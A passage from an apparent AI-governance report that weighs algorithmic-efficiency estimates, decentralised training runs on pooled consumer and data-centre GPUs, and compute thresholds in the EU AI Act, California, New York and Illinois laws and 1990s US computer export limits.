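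The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers pretraining alone, while the two more recent ones capture some of the gains from later stages of training, such as teaching a model to reason at length before it answers. Ho and colleagues tried to leave out distilled models. MIRI kept them in because a developer who wants to catch up will use whatever teacher models exist. That is the right choice for premise 2 as long as there are teacher models, but it makes the sixtyfold figure a poor guide to what a lone developer could do without them. Developers also tune newer models more heavily to the benchmarks, which exaggerates progress on any of these measures.

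Prices provide a rough check. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Hanson's estimate of tenfold, in the Overcoming Bias post, is at the top of that range. Both figures describe the cost of using a model, though, and part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition. Without those two factors, the fall is about threefold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which also quotes Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold for algorithmic progress generally.

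Ho's own guess for Epoch AI in February 2026 was tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. He added that his guess could easily change.

### When a card-year might be enough

The gaming card performs about 3.2 × 10²¹ operations in a year. A capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today, about twice the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B, requires roughly 3,200 times as many. The table shows how long it would take to close that gap at each rate, and the equivalent gap for a model on the scale of Grok 4. The first row uses Gundlach's estimate for very small models.

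| Fall in required compute | Source of the rate | Years until a 10²⁵ capability fits in one card-year | Years for a 5 × 10²⁶ capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold a year | Gundlach, very small models | 17 | 25 |
| 3-fold | The 2024 study | 7 | 11 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.5 | 7 |
| 10-fold | Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 3.5 | 5 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, lower figure | 3 | 4 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, higher figure | 2 | 3 |

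These figures are only extrapolations. No one has shown that any of these rates will hold for years ahead, or that they apply at the scale of a single card. The table also assumes the same card throughout. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year, and if gaming cards kept up with that, seven years would shrink to between five and six. Someone who bought ten cards would save more time, provided the cards could work together (the next section covers pooling).

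In at least one measured case, the compute requirement has fallen to this level. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest training run by a major developer that produced a model scoring 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for lucky guesses. Between early 2023 and early 2025, the figure fell about fiftyfold, from 10²³·¹ operations to 10²¹·⁴. On the gaming card, that cuts the training time from 40 years to less than ten months. When they included small developers, the figure fell nearly 8,000-fold, which would bring the run to about two days, although that count would omit any compute used for a teacher model. But 15% is a very low score, which GPT-4 had easily passed by the time these low-compute models arrived.

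Even the slow rows of the table matter for policy. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and he wants governments to act before then. High estimates of algorithmic progress can therefore be used to argue either that it is too late to restrict AI or that restricting it is urgent.

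### The frontier moves too

Better methods are available to large developers as well as small ones. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, and that better methods raise the effective growth to roughly tenfold. If methods improved sixfold a year, the owner of a gaming card could match the capability of today's 10²⁵ FLOP models after four and a half years. By then, if compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest runs would use about 500 times as much as they do now, along with the same improved methods.

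Mertens and colleagues find that compute explains 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models in their data. Between late 2022 and early 2025, the compute used to train the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry became only 7.5 times as efficient. Better methods account for much more of the improvement in small models than in frontier models.

This argument answers anyone who expects a developer working at home to overtake OpenAI. It is less useful to a legislature that wants to keep a fixed level of capability out of private hands, which Heim and colleagues accept gets harder every year. A successful ban on large training runs would weaken the argument further, because the frontier would stop moving, or move only as fast as methods improve, while hidden developers kept catching up. How far they got would depend on which improvements still work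 at small scale and who could still discover new ones.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Progress on small models seems much slower than the headline estimates. The 2024 study implied that models became about 22,000 times more efficient from 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain experimentally. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total. They estimated that the untested ones added less than another tenfold, which would put the total gain for small models below a hundredfold over the eleven years.

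To find the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues compared two designs at several sizes. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, underlies almost all current language models, and the LSTM was the main design before it. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending that trend to the compute of modern models accounts for most of the missing efficiency. A second change, a better balance between model size and amount of data, also brings larger gains as runs get larger. Together these two changes make up 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

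Josephson's group at the University of Chicago found something similar on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5, compared with factors of 10 to 50 or more for improvements that need large runs. Gundlach estimates that the gain in the NanoGPT speedrun since GPT-2 is 1.6-fold a year with the model's size and data held fixed, and the first row of the table uses this estimate. Including better data and better use of it raises the estimate to about 2.2-fold a year.

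If that pattern holds, the years in the middle of the table are underestimates, because some of the measured progress came from companies using ever larger clusters, which the owner of one card doesn't have. However, Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment larger than about 10¹⁸ operations and projected the results to 10²³. A card-year lies in between, at more than a thousand times the size of their biggest experiments, so neither the slow rate for tiny models nor the fast one for frontier models clearly applies to it.

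There are two further reasons not to rely too heavily on the slow rate. First, Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Second, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that favour scale because they were scaling. Under a lasting limit on compute, researchers would have good reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

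### Whether a compute limit would slow the research

Developing new methods takes experiments, which use compute, so restricting compute might also slow the progress that threatens to undermine the restriction. Barnett (2025) tested this idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pretraining improvements used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the combined speed of the hardware. He then asked how many of the improvements would have been possible under various caps.

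The evidence does not favour restriction, because capping total operations at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the 36 techniques, and so would capping hardware at eight H100s. Training GPT-2 took about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, according to the Epoch AI calculation that Gundlach quotes, which is equivalent to seven months on the gaming card. Nine of the techniques needed almost no computing in total because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although some of those nine needed many chips at once for a short test.

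The transformer is on the list. All the training runs in the 2017 paper add up to 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which the card could perform in less than five days. So the change that Gundlach and colleagues credit with most of the progress at large scale took little compute to discover. Its inventors needed eight graphics chips, though getting its full benefit took much bigger clusters.

Research has come to need more computing since then. Leaving out the improvements that needed almost none, Barnett finds that the operations per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, faster than hardware got cheaper. If that continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10²⁴ operations, or more than 300 years on the card, and a cap would have more effect. His method also misses a good deal of compute, because it counts only published successes and usually stops at the first demonstration, before anyone has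 shown that an idea works in a large model. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher, Alex Paino, who says that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

But the researchers in Barnett's data had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. With less, they would stop unpromising experiments sooner and choose questions that need less of it. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and that governments would have to combine them with other measures. *The Closing Window* names one such measure, restricting the research itself.

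Research would be much harder to restrict if AI systems could do it. The same paper warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress in methods when run on only a few GPUs. If such a model were open-weight and small enough, the first two premises would no longer be separate, since people who could run it at home could also use it to find ways to train its successor with less compute. They would still have to test the methods it proposed, and Ho leans towards thinking that a shortage of compute would hold this process back.

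## Training one model across many scattered machines

If one gaming card needs 160,000 years to train a model on the scale of Grok 4, 160,000 cards might do it in one year. Premise 3 is that people can pool their machines in this way over the internet. They already do so on a small scale. In spring 2026, about 60 outside contributors at a time, most of them with gaming or workstation cards, helped the company Pluralis Research train an 8.6-billion-parameter language model in 40 days. But Grok 4 took about 16,000 times as much compute, and the larger public runs whose developers have named the hardware have mostly relied on data-centre chips.

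### One owner or many

"Decentralised training" often refers to a company linking its own large data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this distributed training, because one organisation coordinates the work, and keeps "decentralised" for runs on machines contributed by a community of owners. Both kinds of training use similar methods, but on very different hardware.

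Large companies are interested in distributed training because few places can supply enough electricity for the biggest runs. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a plan to link 23 sites in the eastern United States with 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre. Each site is near a power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Together the sites could perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in about 100 days, 100 times as many as Grok 4's training took. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

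None of this helps the owner of a gaming card, since even the smallest site in the plan would hold about 110,000 data-centre GPUs. It doesn't hide much from a government either, because only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier run, however many sites they use, as Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz point out in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Premise 3 depends on the other arrangement, in which many owners pool small machines.

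### Five thousand years of waiting

The simplest way to share a training run is to give every machine a full copy of the model and a different part of the data. After each batch of data, the machines average their proposed corrections to the weights, and all apply the same update. Averaging takes less than a second in a data centre but far longer over a home connection, because the corrections are as large as the model.

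Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through an example based on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, which means about 235,000 updates. A typical home connection uploads 60 megabits per second. Sending and receiving 32 bits for every parameter at that speed takes about eight days, so 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years.

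Home machines also differ in speed, go offline without warning and belong to strangers, some of whom may send bad results on purpose. Epoch AI considers these problems important but solvable, and sees bandwidth as a more serious obstacle. Ege Erdil, then a researcher there, told the publication Transformer that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable.

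### How projects cut the traffic, and what they lose

Machines training a model together can communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each machine trains its own copy for up to 500 steps before synchronizing with the others. This cuts traffic up to 500-fold with only a small loss of quality, though the loss grows with the number of copies. According to Epoch AI, going from one copy to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 copies would need six times as much compute as an ordinary run for the same result.

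Machines can also send less each time by rounding the numbers or leaving out the smaller ones. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that combined these methods. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 corrections, at two bits each, which made the messages more than 146 times smaller. It kept a record of what it had left out and added that to later messages. Participants spent 70 seconds exchanging updates for every 20 minutes of computing.

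Epoch AI judges the loss of quality from such methods to be modest, although many of them remain untested at large scale or in combination. It estimates that stronger compression would have allowed INTELLECT-1, a decentralised training run from 2024, to use 64 times as much compute over the same connections, and that overlapping communication with computing would have allowed a further fourfold increase. Together these changes would bring the run to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI expects further improvements and does not think bandwidth will limit decentralised training soon.

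Neither method removes the need for each participant to hold the whole model, which is why Covenant-72B required at least eight B200s, a recent Nvidia data-centre chip, from everyone who joined. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the cost of renting such a set at about $50 an hour and remarks that almost nobody can take part on those terms. (Cruz works for Macrocosmos, which promotes a rival approach.)

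The alternative is to split the model, so that each machine holds a few of its layers and passes intermediate results to the machine with the next few. A card with 24 GB of memory can then help train a model much too large for it, but the machines have to pass results along for every piece of text. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pluralis model in which each handover would have come to 671 megabits without compression, or more than three seconds on the slowest connection the project accepted. The team restricted the form of the intermediate results so that the machines could send a hundredth as much data and still reconstruct the results exactly. This also restricts the model, which has 8.6 billion trainable parameters where an unrestricted version would have about 12 billion.

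Avraham and colleagues report that their model learned almost as well as one trained on a conventional cluster. But the conventional run used the same compression and stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, so it shows that unreliable machines did little harm but does not measure the full loss of quality from training over the internet. In separate experiments with one-billion-parameter models, they found no harm from the compression. The pool was less efficient, processing 63% as much text as an H100 cluster with the same rated computing speed would have.

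*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a way to avoid the constant handovers between machines. Each block of layers gets its own training target, so a machine can work on one block without waiting for the rest. On a small text-prediction task, this method performed almost as well as ordinary training. In a simulated network, quality held up when 86% of the updates arrived in time but dropped sharply when fewer than about 60% did. Longer deadlines let more updates arrive in time but slowed training, which is a serious drawback for home computers on uneven connections.

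### The public runs

The table lists the main public runs. For Consilience, Covenant and Orion, the compute comes from the rule of thumb in the previous section.

| Run | Developer | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Contributors' chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Data-centre: up to 112 H100s |
| Protocol Model 8B | Pluralis Research | 8 billion | 6 × 10²² or more | Not stated by Epoch AI |
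| Consilience 40B | Nous Research | 40 billion | 3 × 10²³ | Not stated by Epoch AI or Lidin and colleagues |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Data-centre: at least eight B200s each |
| Orion-100B | Macrocosmos | 100 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | Data-centre: 48 A100s |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | Mostly gaming and workstation cards |

The early results were weak. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on Epoch's capabilities index, roughly level with a 1.5-billion-parameter Alibaba model trained with a similar amount of compute. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which fits on a gaming card, scores 145. Lidin and colleagues tested a version of Consilience 40B on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test with four options per question. It scored 24.2%, about what guessing would give. The project was still under way, so that score may not show what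 the finished model could do.

Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, did much better, scoring 67.1% on the same test. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ in their data and training recipes, so the comparison is weak evidence of how decentralisation itself affects performance. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter (Clark 2026, *ImportAI 449*) that the model would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned for 2026. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, though no round used contributions from more than 20 of them.

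Orion-100B has more parameters than any other model in the table but took by far the least compute. OpenAI used nearly three times as much to train GPT-2. Cruz explains that Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. Still, the run shows that 48 single GPUs in five American data centres can together hold and update a 100-billion-parameter model. The project leaves gaming cards and Macs to a later stage. A trillion-parameter run on Covenant-72B's old network was still only a plan in April 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026).

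### What the gaming cards achieved

Pluralis-8B is the best evidence for premise 3. A pool of contributors' machines did the training in 40 days, while a single gaming card performing 10¹⁴ operations per second would need nearly ten years. Machines joined the pool 669 times and left 607 times, yet training continued at a steady rate. After one mass departure, the model's performance dipped and then recovered without anyone intervening.

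The machines were less ordinary than "consumer GPUs" suggests. Of the 330 machines that contributed, 55% used RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards. By late June, these made up only about 40% of the machines online, and the most common model was the L40S, a data-centre card. Half the machines had more than 500 GB of main memory and download speeds above 700 megabits per second, so many were probably servers rather than gaming computers. Pluralis also supplied 44 of the roughly 100 machines running at any time, including all those that handled the first and last layers.

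Scaling the run up to Grok 4 in the same 40 days would take about 1.6 million such machines, assuming a pool of that size lost no efficiency. The electricity alone would cost around $100 million, based on the $40 to $50 a month that *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*, from Tom's Hardware, gives for an RTX 4090 running day and night. During the original run, 612 internet addresses asked to join and Pluralis admitted 208, so there were more volunteers than places but far fewer than a run on the scale of Grok 4 would need.

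Paying owners can attract more machines. The same article reports that Salad, a company that rents out people's idle gaming cards, has more than 60,000 active each day. These cards mostly work on separate jobs, which is far easier than training one model together, and Salad's payments may not cover the owners' electricity costs. A preprint claimed that Pearl, a cryptocurrency network, had the equivalent of 320,000 older gaming cards doing arithmetic of no use to AI.

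### How large a pool could become

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. But their compute had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the frontier. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, in mid-2031.

Runs in 2026 have not kept up that pace so far. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience 40B, and Pluralis-8B used about half as much as INTELLECT-1. One or two large projects could still restore the trend, because there are so few runs.

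To judge how far the growth could go, Epoch AI looked at other networks that had pooled computing power from many owners. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is on the scale of GPT-4's training and about 1/25 of Grok 4's. Kryś and colleagues caution that AI training is a very different kind of work, so this speed does not carry over directly. The machines in the Pluralis run averaged only 24% of their rated speed. At that rate, a network of Folding@home's size would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, roughly what OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120B.

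A comparison with Bitcoin gives a much higher figure. Epoch AI values the network's machines and buildings at about $30 billion, which would buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. The comparison shows only how much money a decentralised network can raise. Bitcoin miners' chips can do nothing but mine, so a network that raised as much to train AI would have to spend it on AI chips. Epoch AI expects decentralised projects to get the use of only a fraction of the idle capacity among the world's existing AI chips.

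These comparisons suggest that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and that their current rate of growth could last three to six years. Epoch AI therefore expects that they won't catch up with the frontier this decade. Even if a network gathered enough chips, its methods would leave it somewhat behind a data centre with the same number. Frontier companies have little reason to join such a network, because they can afford to build something more efficient.

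### What could change the forecast

The forecast assumes that the frontier keeps moving. If a law stopped it at the scale of Grok 4, a pool the size of Folding@home would have 25 to 100 times too little compute, depending on how much of its speed it could use. Better methods would close that gap in about three to four years if they cut the compute needed to a third each year, the slower of the main estimates in the previous section. This is the most serious form of premise 3, because it needs a pool no larger than one volunteers have already assembled. But hundreds of thousands of people would have to join an AI training run, perhaps illegally, whereas Folding@home's volunteers were helping with medical research.

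Payment might persuade more people to contribute their machines. In the Pluralis system no participant holds the complete model, and Avraham and colleagues hope that contributors can keep the weights within the network and share the model's income. Nobody has yet shown that this income would cover the electricity, let alone the cards.

A shift towards reinforcement learning would also make it easier to train a model across scattered machines. In this later stage of training, a model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the more successful attempts. The machines that generate attempts rarely need to exchange anything, so they can be slow and far apart. Prime Intellect used more than 800 contributing machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Generating attempts took four times as much compute as updating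 the weights. Later tests suggested that INTELLECT-2 was worse than QwQ-32B, although Kryś and colleagues say that the decentralised method may not be the cause. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

But reinforcement learning, like fine-tuning, needs a pretrained model to start from, so pools of machines that did only reinforcement learning would still depend on whoever published that model.

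### What pooling does to the law's reach

Kryś and colleagues identify several ways decentralised training could weaken regulation. More people could develop advanced models, particularly if companies stopped publishing weights. Governments would find it harder to notice large training runs, and harder to enforce compute thresholds when no single provider hosts the whole run. It might also become impossible to shut a model down. At present, anyone who wants to run an open-weight model at scale needs a data centre, where a government can intervene, but a peer-to-peer network that trained and ran models without an organiser would have no such place.

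No project had reached that point when they wrote, although some developers say it is their goal. The 2026 runs still had organisers. Pluralis decided which machines could join, checked that they ran unmodified software and could expel one by declining to renew its credentials. In Covenant-72B, a validator selected the contributions that counted in each round, and participants exchanged updates through a commercial storage service. A government with jurisdiction over the organiser could order it to stop, as it could a company, but an organiser abroad would be harder to reach. A project that needs a million machines would also be hard to keep secret, because it has to make itself known to their owners.

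Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain relevant, because the new methods change where developers can do the computing but don't reduce the amount needed, and large companies can adopt any improvement that suits them. They also see benefits in decentralised training, which could counter the concentration of power in a few companies and let people contribute private data, such as recordings from their cars, without handing it over. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and society develops good enough defences.

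Epoch AI concludes that if enforcement relies on training taking place in large data centres, the law cannot reliably reach training runs below the size that decentralised projects can manage. Judging by completed runs, that size is about 5 × 10²³ operations for pools of data-centre chips and 3 × 10²² for a pool made up mostly of gaming and workstation cards.

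## Compute thresholds in law and how they age

A compute threshold is a number of operations, or a chip or cluster speed, above which a legal duty or ban applies. The European Union and three American states have written thresholds for AI training into law. All four laws impose duties above their thresholds, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents, but none bans training a model, whatever its size.

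Compute thresholds that forbid training exist only in proposals. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes several tiered systems. One American bill from 2024 would require developers to register smaller models and to get a permit before training larger ones. Other proposals add a top tier where training is banned, with narrow exceptions, and one treaty proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (see *Bans on large training runs and how much hidden work they can tolerate*).

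An outdated reporting threshold makes some companies file unneeded reports and exempts others that should file, whereas an outdated threshold for a ban stops harmless projects or permits dangerous ones.

### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, contained the first compute threshold for AI. Companies had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was roughly five times the compute used for GPT-4 and more than any known model had used. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genes and proteins. A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 would have required developers to report their current and planned training, the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave, and their safety measures.

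*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how the order also set a speed threshold, requiring reports on clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second whose machines were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that speed would take a million gaming cards running at 10¹⁴ operations per second each, and a typical home connection uploads at less than a thousandth of the required rate.

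Ansari thinks the order showed that governments can administer reporting requirements based on compute, though nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company wanted to mislead. The evidence is thin because the order ended in January 2025, after less than fifteen months, and the Commerce Department never finished its rule.

### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the July 2026 text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The act classes such models as posing systemic risk. Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* requires their providers to test them, including adversarially, to assess and reduce the risks, and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been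 able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by another model), according to Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Meeting the threshold creates only a presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after considering other criteria, including its number of parameters and the size or quality of its training data, as Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* sets out.

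Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another provider's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the test is a third of the relevant threshold. The guidelines use 10²³ operations as a rough threshold for ordinary general-purpose models, so the fallback test would be about 3.3 × 10²² operations, or more than ten years of computing on the gaming card. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens takes about a twenty-thousandth of that many operations.

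The 10²³ FLOP threshold does cover some projects outside the big companies. Two of the decentralised runs in the previous section, Consilience 40B and Covenant-72B, used three to five times that much compute. If their developers offer the models in the EU, the developers may have to meet the lighter duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation, although open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties.

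### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer".

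Every frontier developer in California has to publish a short report when it releases a model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. A large developer must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. Only large developers face the act's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that has raised billions from investors but sold little would therefore have to meet the basic duties without facing that penalty.

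New York's law comes closest to requiring a licence. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. The act's disclosure section lists no grounds for the regulator to refuse a statement, so the requirement amounts to registration. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The act also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and exempts academic research at accredited New York universities.

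Legislators weakened New York's RAISE Act before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Governor Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

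The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same threshold and revenue test and a similar filing requirement, but it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish the auditor's report with any necessary redactions. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither of the other two states requires such audits.

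| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Who bears the main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Any provider of such a model | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | The same | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
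| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | The same | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027, plans and audits January 2028 |

Developers everywhere have reason to comply, because the state laws apply to models that people use in those states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the laws effectively cover every major frontier developer in the world. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard.

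### Why a laptop owner is outside all four

New York and Illinois define a "person" to include an individual, so someone working alone could in principle be a frontier developer. In practice, the compute threshold keeps individuals out. The gaming card would need about 3,200 years to reach the European threshold and 32,000 to reach the American one. Even Covenant-72B, the largest completed decentralised training run, used only about a twentieth of the European threshold and a two-hundredth of the American one.

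The American laws count the original training run toward a fine-tuned model's total compute, so someone who spent an evening adapting a very large open-weight model would have a model above the 10²⁶-operation threshold. California and New York exclude such people by covering only developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, that much compute. The Illinois definition is less explicit, but the law's penalties apply only to companies above the revenue threshold.

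Exempting small developers was deliberate. The California Legislature says in its findings that it aimed to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. These laws are therefore not evidence that a legislature tried and failed to reach private developers. They are also little guide to how a ban would work, because the companies they cover already publish much of the required material.

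All four depend on developers' own figures. Ansari points out that neither Europe nor the United States has an independent technical way to check how much compute a developer used, or whether it disclosed every run. To check, an outsider would need records from whoever supplied the chips or computing time.

### The computer export limits of the 1990s

The United States has tried to regulate computing with a fixed numerical threshold before. During and after the Cold War, the government limited exports of fast computers because other countries could use them to design nuclear weapons, break codes or model missiles. From the early 1990s, it measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which exporters calculated from a computer's specifications.

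In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Sales to close allies needed no licence, and an embargo covered the fourth tier. The third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, had a low performance limit for military buyers and a higher one for civilian buyers. The government raised both limits repeatedly.

| Change announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
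|---|---|---|
| In force from January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The lower limit rose 95-fold in six years. Processors kept getting faster, and manufacturers put several of them into ordinary business servers, so a limit meant for supercomputers soon covered those servers too.

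In 1997, Congress made the export threshold for computers slower to revise. After Silicon Graphics had sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence, Congress required exporters to notify the government before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. The president could raise that figure only after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days.

Apple launched the Power Mac G4 at the end of August 1999, during one of these waits. President Clinton had announced a higher limit in July, but the old one still applied. The G4 exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, so a desktop computer that any American could buy in a shop fell under controls designed for supercomputers. Apple used this in a television advertisement that showed tanks surrounding the machine. Apple claimed the G4 could perform more than a billion floating-point operations per second, about a hundred-thousandth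 of the speed this report assumes for a gaming card.

People often tell this story alongside that of Sony's PlayStation 2, which was a Japanese case. In April 2000, Japan's trade ministry placed the console under export controls because its graphics processing might be useful for guiding missiles. Anyone sending more than 50,000 yen's worth abroad, which meant two consoles, needed approval.

In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which investigates government programmes for Congress, criticised the decision behind the American limits of 1996. The administration had relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widely available to control. The office found too little evidence for that conclusion and said the government had not properly assessed what foreign militaries could do with such machines. Governments can therefore raise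 a limit too readily as well as too slowly.

By December 2000 the office had concluded that the system was ineffective because buyers could link many permitted computers into a cluster faster than any single machine the rules prohibited. Raising the limit could not fix this, since MTOPS measured the speed of each computer, which no longer showed how much computing a buyer could do. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which counts only high-precision arithmetic and gives extra weight to processors of the type used in supercomputers.

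Today's training thresholds avoid part of this problem. They count all the operations in a run, so splitting the work between many machines doesn't reduce the total. A home computer also won't reach them soon just by getting faster. If gaming cards improved 1.5-fold a year, it would take about 20 years before one card could perform 10²⁵ operations in a year, and about 26 years for 10²⁶. The limits of the 1990s applied to the machines that were improving, so one new computer model could exceed them. But in both systems, a fixed number is useful only as long as it measures what the government is worried about, a weakness the General Accounting Office found in 2000.

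### What training compute leaves out

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger model released less than a year earlier. By the usual rule of thumb, Meta's model took about a fifth as much compute to train.

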